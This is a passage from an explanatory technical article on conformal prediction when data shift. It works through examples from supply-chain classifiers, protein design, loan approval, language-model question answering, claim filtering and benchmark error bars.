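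Lee suggests treating a model as vulnerable if C exceeds 40%. This rule flagged five tasks, and two of them, the sales office and the shipping point, were false alarms. The shipping point is a false alarm only if judged by its median run, which lost 1.2 points. Its average loss was 18.5 points. Lee attributes the sales office's good coverage to a feature whose values mostly recurred, and adds an exception to the rule for such features. The exception is based on this task alone, which was easy for a simpler reason.

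The threshold lies in a gap between the concentrations of the same eight tasks, and Lee judged its performance after seeing their test coverage. Eight further datasets provide a fairer test. The rule correctly flagged a forest-cover dataset on which coverage fell by 81.8 points, but missed a network-intrusion dataset on which it fell by an average of 15.9 points. It correctly left the other six unflagged, but four of those were easy cases because they had no real shift. Across all 16 tasks, the rank correlation is 0.85, which the four easy cases help raise.

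The correlation was weaker for four other kinds of model, and not statistically significant for any of them. It was 0.67 for CatBoost and 0.55 for XGBoost, two other gradient-boosting programs, 0.43 for a neural network, and 0.30 for random forests. Random forests average trees that learn independently, so they rarely depend as heavily on one feature. The neural network lost 78 points on the sales group even though its concentration was only 27.5%.

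CatBoost lost 1.1 points on the shipping condition despite a concentration of 53.7%. That figure comes from a single run, but it suggests that LightGBM itself may have contributed to the failures. In Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LightGBM ranked the labels worse than a baseline that favours the most common label on three tasks: payment terms, sales group and shipping point. XGBoost did well on all three. These three tasks are also among the four with the largest losses of coverage, although the two studies used different settings.

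### What correction and retraining recovered

Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the level after each outcome, raised coverage by 47.5 points for the shipping condition, 60.0 for the payment terms and 71.8 for the sales group. The prediction sets for the shipping condition contained about 30% of the 45 labels, or 13 to 14. The sets for the sales group grew to 74–89% of the 459 labels, or at least 340 suggestions for a single field. Lee considers only the shipping-condition sets usable.

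In a ten-run comparison, a modified score that penalises long lists of labels cut the sales group's loss from 73.5 to 10.4 points, though the average set still had 232 labels. The shipping condition's loss rose from 60.4 to 67.8 points.

Retraining each quarter raised coverage by 18.9 points for the shipping condition and 15.5 for the payment terms, but by only 2.2 for the sales group, which started at 0.0%. The gains came mostly in the last two months of the test. Lee made this comparison with a single seed, and 18.9 points is less than the typical difference between two LightGBM runs on the same data. The result was not significant after correction for testing three tasks. Retraining also requires more labelled data, because a retrained model needs a new threshold and the latest labelled orders can't be used for both training and calibration.

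A larger experiment gives better evidence on when to retrain, though it measured accuracy instead of coverage. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations with a linear classifier and a limited number of retrainings. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, a regular schedule was 9 to 16 points more accurate than policies that waited for errors to rise, on synthetic data with sudden or gradual drift. With a simple error threshold, noise triggered about two-thirds or more of the retrainings before the drift began. When the model updated itself after every labelled case, no retraining policy made a practical difference.

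Retraining whenever the inputs change would be wasteful. In a set of card transactions that Dasari examined and rejected for the experiment, 190 of 428 features had shifted, but the fraud model's performance did not consistently fall. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) treats the decision as a comparison of costs. Suppose retraining costs as much as 500 wrong predictions and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month. Retraining is then worthwhile if it lowers the error rate by more than 5 percentage points for one month, or by more than 1 point for five months. The user has to forecast that improvement, because a shift detector doesn't estimate it.

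## Protein design, where the model chooses its own test cases

In protein design, the model causes the distribution shift, whereas the supply-chain classifiers had no influence on which orders arrived. A laboratory measures a property such as brightness, called *fitness*, for a few hundred proteins and trains a model to predict it from a protein's sequence. The laboratory then uses the model to propose sequences with higher predicted fitness than any measured so far, and measures some of them. The new cases therefore depend on the training data and come from the region where the model predicts the highest fitness.

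### High predictions and large errors

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidate proteins, 900 have a true fitness of 1.0 and 100 have a true fitness of 1.5. In each group, the model's prediction is exactly right for 90% of the proteins, 0.5 too high for 5% and 0.5 too low for 5%. An interval of the prediction plus or minus 0.2 then contains the true fitness for 90% of the candidates.

| Predicted fitness | Proteins | Covered | Coverage |
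|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| 1.0 | 815 | 810 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0 | 0% |

An engineer who picks every protein with a predicted fitness of at least 1.5 gets 140, and the intervals cover 90 of them (64%). The model overestimated the fitness of the other 50. If the engineer picks only the top five, the intervals miss all five. Sorting by predicted fitness moves up both good proteins and those whose fitness the model overestimates.

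The loss of coverage can be as large in real data. In a test on house prices, *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) found that 90% intervals covered only 61.5% of the cases selected for follow-up. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) gives drug discovery as another example, since scientists often follow up only the compounds with the highest predictions.

If the selection rule is a fixed cut-off on the prediction, a simple repair described by Angelopoulos and colleagues is to set the error threshold using only the calibration cases that the rule would also select. In the example, 36% of those cases have an error of 0.5, so the interval widens to plus or minus 0.5 and covers all 140 proteins. This works only if enough calibration cases pass the cut-off, and a designer who wants a protein better than any measured so far may have none.

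### Feedback covariate shift

In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call the general situation *feedback covariate shift*. The training cases are i.i.d., and the laboratory uses them to choose a distribution of new inputs, then draws the new protein from it. The relation between sequence and fitness doesn't change.

If the laboratory has plenty of data, it can use split conformal prediction. Once the model is fixed, the distribution of designs is fixed too, and the calibration cases were not used to choose it. The problem is then an ordinary covariate shift, and likelihood-ratio weights like those for the election counties give a coverage guarantee.

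A laboratory with 96 measured proteins may not want to keep half of them out of training. Full conformal prediction avoids the split, but then the ordinary weights are no longer correct. Those weights reflect how likely each of the n+1 cases is to be the new one. Under feedback, if protein i had been the new one, the laboratory would have trained on a different set of proteins and so would have designed from a different distribution. The weight has to use that other distribution:

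vᵢ = p̃(Xᵢ; D₋ᵢ) / p(Xᵢ).

Here p is the density of the training sequences, and D₋ᵢ contains every case except i, including the new protein. The numerator is the density that the design procedure would give to protein i after training on D₋ᵢ. Since the new protein's fitness is unknown, the method goes through a grid of candidate values:

1. Add the new protein to the data with a candidate fitness y.
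2. For each training protein i, retrain the model without i. Use this model to calculate both the score of protein i and its weight vᵢ.
3. Score the new protein with the model trained on the original data, and weight it in the same way.
4. Accept y if the new protein's score is at most the weighted 90% quantile of all n+1 scores.

To see how much retraining can matter, suppose the laboratory samples sequences with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness), where λ, the *inverse temperature*, controls how strongly the sampling favours high predictions. If leaving protein i out of the training data lowers its predicted fitness from 1.0 to 0.8, its weight falls by a factor of exp(0.2λ), ignoring the change in the normalising constant. This factor is 1.5 at λ = 2 and 3.3 at λ = 6. Ordinary weights are therefore a reasonable approximation when leaving out one protein changes the predictions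 little and λ is small.

The guarantee of at least 90% coverage holds for any sample size and any model, but only under five conditions. The training sequences must be i.i.d. A given sequence must have the same distribution of measured fitness in both batches, which a change of assay could violate. The design procedure must not depend on the order of the training data, and it must propose only sequences that could have occurred in the training data. The laboratory must also know both densities.

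The last premise is easier to satisfy here than in most applications. Laboratories often create training sequences by random mutation with known probabilities, and some design algorithms sample from an explicit distribution. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) points out that most algorithms define their distribution only implicitly, so the user has to estimate the density ratio. To do so, the user can generate as many designs as needed on a computer, whereas an election analyst has a fixed number of counties.

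The premises don't fit the most common practice well. According to the review *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*, laboratories widely use greedy selection, which takes the top predictions in each round. A procedure that always picks the single best prediction gives every other sequence a probability of zero. A training protein therefore has zero weight unless it would have been the top prediction after retraining. If no training protein would have been, the new protein has all the weight and the interval is the whole number line.

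### Fluorescent proteins

Most designed proteins have no known fitness until someone makes them, so design methods are hard to test. Fannjiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dataset built from two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. It contains the measured blue and red brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, so they could look up the fitness of any design. They added simulated measurement noise to each lookup.

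Each trial trained ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 random sequences, drew one design with λ between 0 and 6, and built a 90% interval for it. Each setting had 2,000 trials. Most random sequences had a blue fitness below 0.5, while many designs with λ of 4 or more reached about 1.5.

For blue fluorescence, coverage met the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. They widened as λ rose and narrowed with more training data. With 96 training sequences at λ = 4, and with 96 or 192 at λ = 6, many intervals contained the entire range of fitness in the dataset, from 0.09 to 1.61, which made them valid but uninformative to the engineer.

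Ordinary covariate-shift weights ignore the feedback and have no coverage guarantee here. In this experiment they did not cause undercoverage, but they often gave wider intervals than necessary. The excess coverage generally grew with larger λ and less data.

Interval width, as well as predicted fitness, matters to a designer choosing λ. For red fluorescence, the average predicted fitness kept rising with λ, but the intervals widened so quickly that the share lying entirely above the fitness of one of the parent proteins fell above λ = 2. For blue fluorescence, this share kept rising up to λ = 6.

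Calculating the intervals would be slow with most models. The grid had 111 candidate values, so one interval from 384 proteins would require training 385 × 111 = 42,735 models. With ridge regression, each prediction is a linear function of the candidate value, so 385 models are enough. Gaussian processes allow the same shortcut.

### Virus shells for gene therapy

The second experiment had enough data to split between training and calibration. Gene therapies often use the shell, or capsid, of an adeno-associated virus to carry genes into cells, but many variants of the shell fail to assemble around their cargo. Fannjiang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 7.6 million variants to predict how well each one packages its cargo. They held out a million more, used 10,000 of these for calibration in each of 500 trials, and drew variants from the rest by rejection sampling so that they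 followed the design distribution.

Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. Up to λ = 4, almost no prediction sets were infinite, and the finite ones grew little. At λ = 7, more than 17% were infinite. An infinite set always contains the outcome, so with 90% coverage overall, the finite sets contained the outcome only about 88% of the time. The researchers suggest λ = 4 or 5 as an acceptable compromise.

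*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) repeated the capsid experiment with three methods that predict a whole distribution of outcomes. Coverage of their 90% intervals was below 90% without weights, and close to 90% or slightly above it with them. At λ = 7, the effective sample size dropped sharply and the intervals became much wider, even with 10,000 calibration cases.

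Their paper also allows for error in estimated weights by putting a range around each one and taking the widest resulting interval. In a simulated covariate shift, coverage with one of the three methods was 83% without weights, 91% with estimated weights and 95% with ranges around those weights.

### Several rounds of design

Laboratories usually repeat the cycle, adding each round's measurements to the data. The first n proteins are random, and each later protein depends on all those before it. The one-round weights are then wrong, because some of the calibration proteins are themselves designs.

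Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, show that correct weights exist for any sequence of cases whose joint density f is known. The weight of case i is the share of the total density that belongs to orderings in which i comes last:

wᵢ = (sum of f over orderings that end with i) / (sum of f over all orderings).

Three cases a, b and c have six orderings, and the weight of a comes from the two that end in a. If the data are exchangeable, all orderings have the same density and every weight is 1/3. The one-round weights above are another special case. A guarantee therefore doesn't require exchangeability if someone knows f. Nobody knows f for electricity prices or epidemics, so the theorem is of no practical help there.

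In protein design, the laboratory knows the part of f it needs. The density of fitness given sequence is the same in every ordering, so it cancels. This leaves the algorithm's probability of choosing each protein given the earlier data, which the laboratory can calculate because it runs the algorithm.

The remaining obstacle is the number of orderings. With 32 initial proteins and a fifth design to predict, there are 37 cases and about 10⁴³ orderings. Many of these have equal density because the first 32 proteins are i.i.d. and the model ignores the order of its training data, so the calculation needs on the order of 52 million terms (33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37). To reduce this further, Prinster and colleagues keep only the choice probabilities from the latest d rounds. With d = 2, the number falls to 36 × 37 = 1,332. This makes the guarantee approximate, but it gets closer to exact as d increases.

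They tested this on the same fluorescent proteins, starting with 32 chosen at random. With ridge regression, λ = 8 and d = 2, coverage stayed above the 90% target in all five rounds for both colours, while coverage with the one-round weights fell below the target in some of the middle rounds. With a neural network and split data, weights from three or four rounds kept coverage on target for ten rounds, but some intervals were infinite.

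Another experiment tested *active learning*, in which the model selects the cases it is most uncertain about and trains on their outcomes. Over 70 queries on four datasets, weights from three rounds maintained coverage where other methods, including adaptive conformal inference, lost it.

The laboratory can prevent infinite intervals by capping the probability that the algorithm chooses any one case, so that the new case's weight stays below 10% of the total. In the active-learning tests, such a cap removed all infinite intervals without reducing coverage, but on some datasets the model's error fell more slowly at first.

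### Using the intervals to decide how far to go

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend comparing interval widths at several values of λ and choosing an acceptable one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the guarantee applies to a design procedure fixed in advance. If the engineer picks λ after looking at the intervals, the choice adds a link between the data and the new protein that the weights don't account for. The published coverage figures don't test this, because λ was fixed in each trial.

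Conformal policy control includes the choice of procedure in the calibration. It starts from a safe procedure with known results and lets a new procedure make any design at most β times as likely as the safe one does. If 5% of the safe procedure's designs fail and β is 2, at most 10% of the new procedure's designs can fail. The method uses the safe procedure's data to find a less pessimistic limit. It begins with a low β and raises it as long as the estimated failure rate, plus a margin, stays within the user's tolerance.

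The method controls an expected loss, such as the share of proteins that can't be made, and doesn't produce an interval for each protein's fitness. Its guarantee also requires the calibration to be stable when one data point changes. In the paper's tests on optimising biological sequences, moderate risk limits sometimes led to better designs, because the algorithm wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible ones.

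### When rejected cases have no outcome

A laboratory can measure any protein it can make, but many organisations see outcomes only for the cases their model has selected. For example, a lender might use a model to predict how much of a loan each applicant would repay. The lender approves applicants with high predictions and never learns what the others would have repaid.

If approval depends on a fixed cut-off and nothing else changes, past approved loans are exchangeable with future ones, and the lender can calibrate on them. But these loans provide no information about rejected applicants. Suppose the lender approves 70% of applicants and its intervals cover 90% of those. Coverage over all applicants could then be anywhere from 63%, if the intervals would miss every rejected applicant, to 93%, if they would miss none. More approved loans can't narrow this range. Recording the cut-off doesn't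 help either, because applicants below it had no chance of approval, and no finite weight on the approved loans can correct for their absence.

Randomising some approvals changes this. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are strong and half are weak, and the lender approves every strong applicant and a random 10% of the weak ones. It then observes outcomes for 500 strong applicants and about 50 weak ones. Weighting each loan by one divided by its probability of approval gives each group a total weight of about 500, matching the full set of applicants. This is a covariate shift with a known ratio, so if the model was trained on separate data, its prediction intervals have a coverage guarantee across all applicants, including those the lender would normally reject.

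| Chance of approval for weak applicants | Weak outcomes seen | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 182 |
| 1% | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| 0% | 0 | none | no guarantee for all applicants |

At 1%, five loans carry half of the total weight, so a lender that wants fewer risky loans gets a much noisier threshold.

The lender has to record the probability of approval at the time of the decision. Suppose a loan officer also considers an interview impression that isn't in the data. Approved applicants may then repay more than rejected ones with identical records would have, and weights based on those records can't correct for the difference. The same problem arose for counties whose unseen votes delayed their count. If the officer sets a probability of approval above zero, records it and lets a random draw decide, the weights are correct even though nobody wrote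 down the impression. The lender also needs such a probability for a new applicant before it can calculate an interval.

Retraining on approved loans brings back the feedback between rounds. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that ratios for individual cases correct for the difference between an old and a new policy, but not for the dependence created when past outcomes shape the next policy. The lender can avoid this dependence by fixing the model and approval rule before the latest round of loans and calibrating only on that round. Otherwise it needs the multi-round weights, which use the same recorded probabilities.

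*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* studies a stricter case, in which a system never sees the outcome of any prediction it uses. To learn outcomes, it must sometimes query one instead of making a prediction. Over T cases, the fraction queried and the possible shortfall in expected coverage both shrink as T^(−1/3). Ignoring constant factors, that means about 100 queries in 1,000 cases and 10,000 in a million. For the lender, the nearest equivalent of a query is a loan it approves regardless of the model's prediction.

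## Language models asked about unfamiliar subjects

A laboratory that designs proteins can often calculate how likely its algorithm was to choose each one. The developer of a language model can't calculate this for questions, because users decide what to ask. A company might calibrate its prediction sets on medical questions and then find that users also ask about law. The new questions come without answers, but the company can immediately compare their text with the calibration questions to see at least some of the differences.

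### Prediction sets for multiple-choice answers

For a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns each option's letter a probability of being the next thing it writes. An option's score is one minus that probability. If the calibration questions give a threshold of 0.70, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.35, the set is {C, D}. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) proposes asking the model again with only the options in the set. The second question is easier, but if the set missed the right answer, the model can no longer choose it.

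Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested these prediction sets on LLaMA-13B, an early open model. They used a 90% coverage target and 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Average set size ranged from 2.4 of the four options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic, so many sets ruled out very little. When they calibrated and tested on random halves of the same subject, coverage was close to the target, as random splitting guarantees. When they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage was about 83%. It stayed closer to 90% between related subjects of similar difficulty, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

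The 83% is weak evidence on its own. Some subjects may have had little more than 100 questions, so chance could move measured coverage by about four points, and the researchers picked this example from 240 possible pairs.

### Sixteen models and 272 pairs of subjects

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, so chance is less likely to explain its results. Their paper, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They used about 10,000 six-option MMLU questions in 17 subjects, or nearly 600 per subject. For each of 16 open models, from families such as Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs.

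With ordinary split conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model had pairs of subjects with coverage well below 90%. For several models, coverage was below 90% in more than half of the pairs. The correction that Lin and colleagues propose raised median coverage for all 16 models and left far fewer pairs with very low coverage, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger. These models are old and much less accurate than current ones, so the size of the shortfalls in coverage may not carry over to newer systems.

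Coverage rose most for the pairs where it had been lowest and changed little where it was already adequate. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method corrects for the shift and doesn't just enlarge every set, but uniform enlargement could produce much the same pattern. If larger sets recover half of all missed answers, coverage rises from 70% to 85%, but only from 90% to 95%. A comparison with ordinary sets of the same average size would distinguish between the two explanations.

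### From a classifier to weights

The method starts from the likelihood-ratio weights described for the election counties and estimates them with a classifier, as in the airfoil experiment. This is harder with text, because almost every prompt is unique. Lin and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Convert each calibration prompt and each new prompt into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers, with a model trained to give texts of similar meaning similar lists.
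2. Train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones by their embeddings.
3. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability p of being new, estimate its density ratio as p/(1−p), multiplied by the number of calibration prompts and divided by the number of new ones.
4. Use this ratio as the weight of each calibration prompt.
5. Give the new prompt a weight λ that doesn't depend on its own ratio, and set the threshold at the weighted 90% quantile of the scores, with the new prompt's score counted as infinite.

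To see why step 3 works, suppose there are as many new prompts as old ones, and prompts about contracts are three times as common among the new ones. Three in four contract prompts are then new, so an accurate classifier gives them p = 0.75, and 0.75/0.25 = 3, the correct ratio.

Results were similar with three embedding models and with three kinds of classifier, including plain logistic regression. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on a particular embedding model or classifier.

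### Limiting the weight of the new prompt

Without the change in step 5, the method often returns every possible answer. A classifier given 384 numbers per prompt can separate two subjects almost perfectly. Suppose it is trained on 500 calibration prompts and 500 new ones, and it gives each calibration prompt a 0.02 probability of being new and each new prompt 0.98. Each calibration prompt then has a weight of 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, and all 500 have a total weight of 10.2. A single new prompt has a weight of 0.98/0.02 = 49, which is 83% of the combined total. The calibration prompts have the other 17%, but a finite threshold requires 90%.

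These sets are valid and reflect a real lack of information. If every kind of new prompt can also occur in the calibration distribution, the true ratios average 1 over that distribution. An average of 0.02 suggests that nearly all the new prompts are of kinds missing from the calibration data.

The first version of the paper set λ to 1, and the later version sets it to the largest weight of any calibration prompt. In the example, the choice makes a large difference:

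| Weight of the new prompt | Its share of the total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ratio, 49 | 83% | Infinite, so the set contains every answer |
| 1 | 8.9% | 495th smallest of the 500 scores |
| Largest calibration weight, 0.0204 | 0.2% | 451st smallest, as with no correction |

With λ = 1, the prediction sets grow when all the calibration prompts look unlike the new ones. Under the later rule, multiplying every calibration weight by the same number doesn't change the sets, so if all the calibration prompts are equally unlike the new ones, the user gets ordinary conformal sets and no warning. The later rule helps only when some calibration prompts resemble the new subject more than others do.

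The reason for the later rule is a theorem by Lin and colleagues, which extends the lower bound on coverage for drifting data to weights estimated from the prompts. As before, the proof requires the new case to weigh at least as much as any calibration case. Ratios that vary around an average of 1 must sometimes exceed 1, so λ = 1 can violate this condition.

Under the later rule, the new prompt's share of the weight lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. At a 90% target, the threshold is therefore always finite if n_eff is at least 81 and always infinite if it is below 9. In tests, raising λ to as much as five times the largest calibration weight increased coverage only slightly, but the prediction sets grew quickly. When λ was a quarter or half of that weight, coverage fell below the target for some pairs of subjects.

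The user gets smaller prediction sets but loses the exact guarantee that known likelihood ratios provide. The remaining guarantee is 90% coverage minus a gap that nobody can measure without answers from the new subject.

### Similar prompts with different errors

Lin and colleagues also bound the gap in terms of the embeddings. Let L be the most that the distribution of scores can change, in total variation distance, per unit of distance between two embeddings. If the scores are independent given the embeddings, the gap is at most 2L times the average distance between the calibration prompts and the new one, computed with the normalized weights. The bound is useful only if L is small, that is, if prompts with similar embeddings have similar errors.

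*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, tested 29 language models on choosing the repair or inspection that fits a fault condition, such as a temperature above a limit. The best model averaged 73.6%. When the researchers inverted the conditions, it still chose the original answer, now wrong, 63% of the time, so it was right at most 37% of the time. An original question and its inverted version share most of their words, and an embedding model may well place them close together. A classifier would then barely distinguish calibration questions from deployment questions, and the weights would stay near 1 while coverage fell.

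This is concept shift relative to the embedding, because the same position now has a different error distribution. The same risk arose in the election model with counties that had identical demographics but different votes. A developer can check for this by labelling a small sample of new prompts and comparing their scores with those of the nearest calibration prompts.

### Filtering the claims in a written answer

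A written answer has no short list of options, so conformal methods for text often remove doubtful statements instead. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced this approach in 2024. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies it for models that answer from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). One program splits the answer into separate claims, and another, the scorer, rates how well the documents support each claim. A filter then keeps only the claims that score above a threshold.

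To set the threshold, the user needs calibration answers in which someone has labelled every claim true or false. Suppose one answer has true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and a false claim with a score of 0.6. The lowest threshold that leaves only true claims is 0.6. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, the user finds this threshold for each question and uses the 90th smallest.

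The rank argument then applies to whole questions. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, then with probability at least 90% the chosen threshold is at or above the one required for that question, and every remaining claim is true. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter keeps only the first claim in the example answer and discards two true claims along with the false one.

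Chen and colleagues tested the filter on biographies, mathematics problems and questions from search-engine users. They supplied the right reference text each time, so retrieval errors did not affect the results. They compared two kinds of scorer: language models that state their confidence in a claim, and small *entailment* models trained to judge whether one text supports another.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the claims as true or false. On 200 claims, it agreed with each of two human annotators about 77% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labels are therefore about as good as one person's judgement. A 95% guarantee refers to agreement with these labels, so it can't be more reliable than they are.

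### Shifts and distractors

In the first robustness test, the answers came from smaller open models, but the 50 calibration examples came from GPT-4. When Qwen3-4B wrote and scored the answers, the share of answers with no false claims could fall below the target, especially at high targets and most clearly in mathematics. Some entailment scorers stayed on target but discarded many more true claims. With Llama-3.2-3B, the entailment scorers also did worse, and the guarantee often failed on all three datasets. With SmolLM2-360M, the failures were clearest in mathematics and the search questions.

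A threshold set from 50 calibration examples is noisy, so small shortfalls could be due to chance. For comparison, the researchers also calibrated on 50 questions answered by the same model as in the test. They conclude that calibration must use the same generator and scorer as deployment. The next case shows that smaller changes, such as a new temperature, compression or prompt template, can also matter.

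In the second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with *distractors*, false claims that GPT-5-nano had written as plausible errors. They left the calibration answers unchanged. The share of answers with no false claims fell sharply as distractors increased, and the current scorers, both entailment models and language models, did not reliably prevent this. In mathematics, where changing one number can make a claim false, the share fell rapidly even at 10%.

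The guarantee is sensitive to distractors because a single false claim makes an answer fail. Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of passing, and each distractor independently has a 20% chance of getting through the filter. One distractor lowers the answer's chance of passing to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and three lower it to 46%. The experiment is a stress test, since nobody knows how often such claims would appear in practice, but it shows that a scorer can meet the target on ordinary errors and miss it on convincing ones.

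Adding distractors to the calibration answers as well can restore the guarantee if the user does not underestimate how common they will be in the test data. When distractors made up 25% of the test claims, calibrating with 10% left factuality far below the target. Calibrating with 25% or more raised it to the target, but the filter then deleted many answers entirely.

### Empty answers that count as correct

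An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so it satisfies the guarantee, and a filter that removed every claim from every answer would score 100%. Suppose the filter removes every claim from 60% of answers, and 75% of the remaining answers contain only true claims. The measured factuality is 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 90%, which meets a 90% target even though one in four non-empty answers contains a false claim.

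Empty answers raise the reported factuality in claim filtering, whereas an empty prediction set counts as a miss. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that are not empty and the factuality of those answers alone, and they check whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question. When the factuality target was high, the filter often left little useful text, even without distribution shift.

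A larger scorer did not reliably help. On biographies, an entailment model matched or beat language-model scorers with less than a hundredth of the computation, but in mathematics the language-model scorers kept more of the true claims.

### Benchmark questions that share a passage

Developers also use questions like these to estimate a model's accuracy, and the usual error bar assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get all of them wrong. Like several biopsies from one patient, such questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

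Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists already used. Let sᵢ be the score on question i, s̄ the average over n questions, and SE the ordinary standard error. Then

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. A pair adds to the error if the model gets both questions right or both wrong, and reduces it if the results differ.

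If every group has m questions and any two in a group have correlation ρ, the squared error grows on average by a factor of 1 + (m−1)ρ. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. For 1,000 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the questions provide as much information as about 270 independent ones (1,000/3.7). If the model answers 80% correctly, the 95% margin of error is 4.8 points instead of 2.5.

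Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column follows from the ratios:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |

DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension. DROP has almost three times as many questions but provides less information about a model's accuracy. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28, close to the one in the example.

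Generating questions from templates can produce much stronger clustering. The 6,690 questions in DiagnosticIQ come from 118 rules, and De Silva and colleagues estimate that the questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model with 74% accuracy, the clustering widens the margin of error from about 1 percentage point to between 7 and 8. The top three models were within one point of each other, and tests that used rules instead of questions as the unit of analysis could not distinguish them.

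In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of up to 100 questions and found that clustered intervals were also too narrow on small benchmarks, because the formula relies on an approximation that needs many groups. A Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group kept its coverage at every size, although the simulated data came from that same model, which favours it. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now computes clustered errors directly from evaluation results.

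Clustering also makes conformal thresholds noisier. Noonan (2026) proves in *The Exceedance Design Effect* that, for many groups of equal size m, the variance of the true coverage grows by the same factor, 1 + (m−1)ρ. Here ρ is the correlation between whether one question's score exceeds the threshold and whether another score from the same group does. It can differ greatly from the correlation between the scores. For a model answering questions about paragraphs in the SQuAD 2.0 benchmark, the estimated correlation between scores was about zero, but the correlation for exceeding the 90th percentile was 0.064.

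The loss of information depends on the target. In a collection of documents that Noonan examined, 1,000 rows carried as much information as 217 independent ones for a threshold at the median, and as much as 621 for one at the 95th percentile. The result applies to new questions from new groups in the same population, so it doesn't cover questions on a different subject.

Whether to treat whole subjects as groups depends on what the user wants to know. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and treated its 14 subjects as groups of about 859 questions. The median design effect for the difference between two models was 1.88, but for two of the nine pairs it was 6.7 and 31.5. In groups this large, a correlation of 0.036 within subjects produces the highest figure. These estimates are rough because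 there are only 14 groups. If a user cares only about average accuracy on those 14 subjects, differences between the subjects are not sampling error and need no correction. The correction matters when a user wants to know which model will do better on a new subject, because the 14 subjects are then the sample.

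## Language models run with settings changed after calibration

Prediction sets can lose coverage even when users keep asking the same kinds of questions and nobody retrains the model. The coverage guarantee relies on comparing the ranks of scores, and a language model's scores depend on both the question and how a company runs the model. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, call this *inference-time model shift*.

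The two settings studied are *temperature* and *quantization*. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely options. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but changes the probabilities somewhat.

Changing a language model's settings changes the distribution of the scores, so a threshold that gave 90% coverage under the old settings is not guaranteed to do so under the new ones. Doula and Mühlhäuser give an extreme example in which every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, so coverage is zero. The rule against changing a model after fitting it therefore applies to a language model's settings too.

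### An old threshold at a new temperature

Suppose a question has four options, B is the right answer, and an option's score is one minus its probability. Calibration at temperature 1 gave a threshold of 0.80, so the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.20. If each answer is a single letter, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares each probability before rescaling.

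| Temperature | A | B (right) | C | D | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 | A, B, C |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | A, B |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 | A |

The model ranks the options in the same order each time, but at 0.5 the old threshold excludes the right answer.

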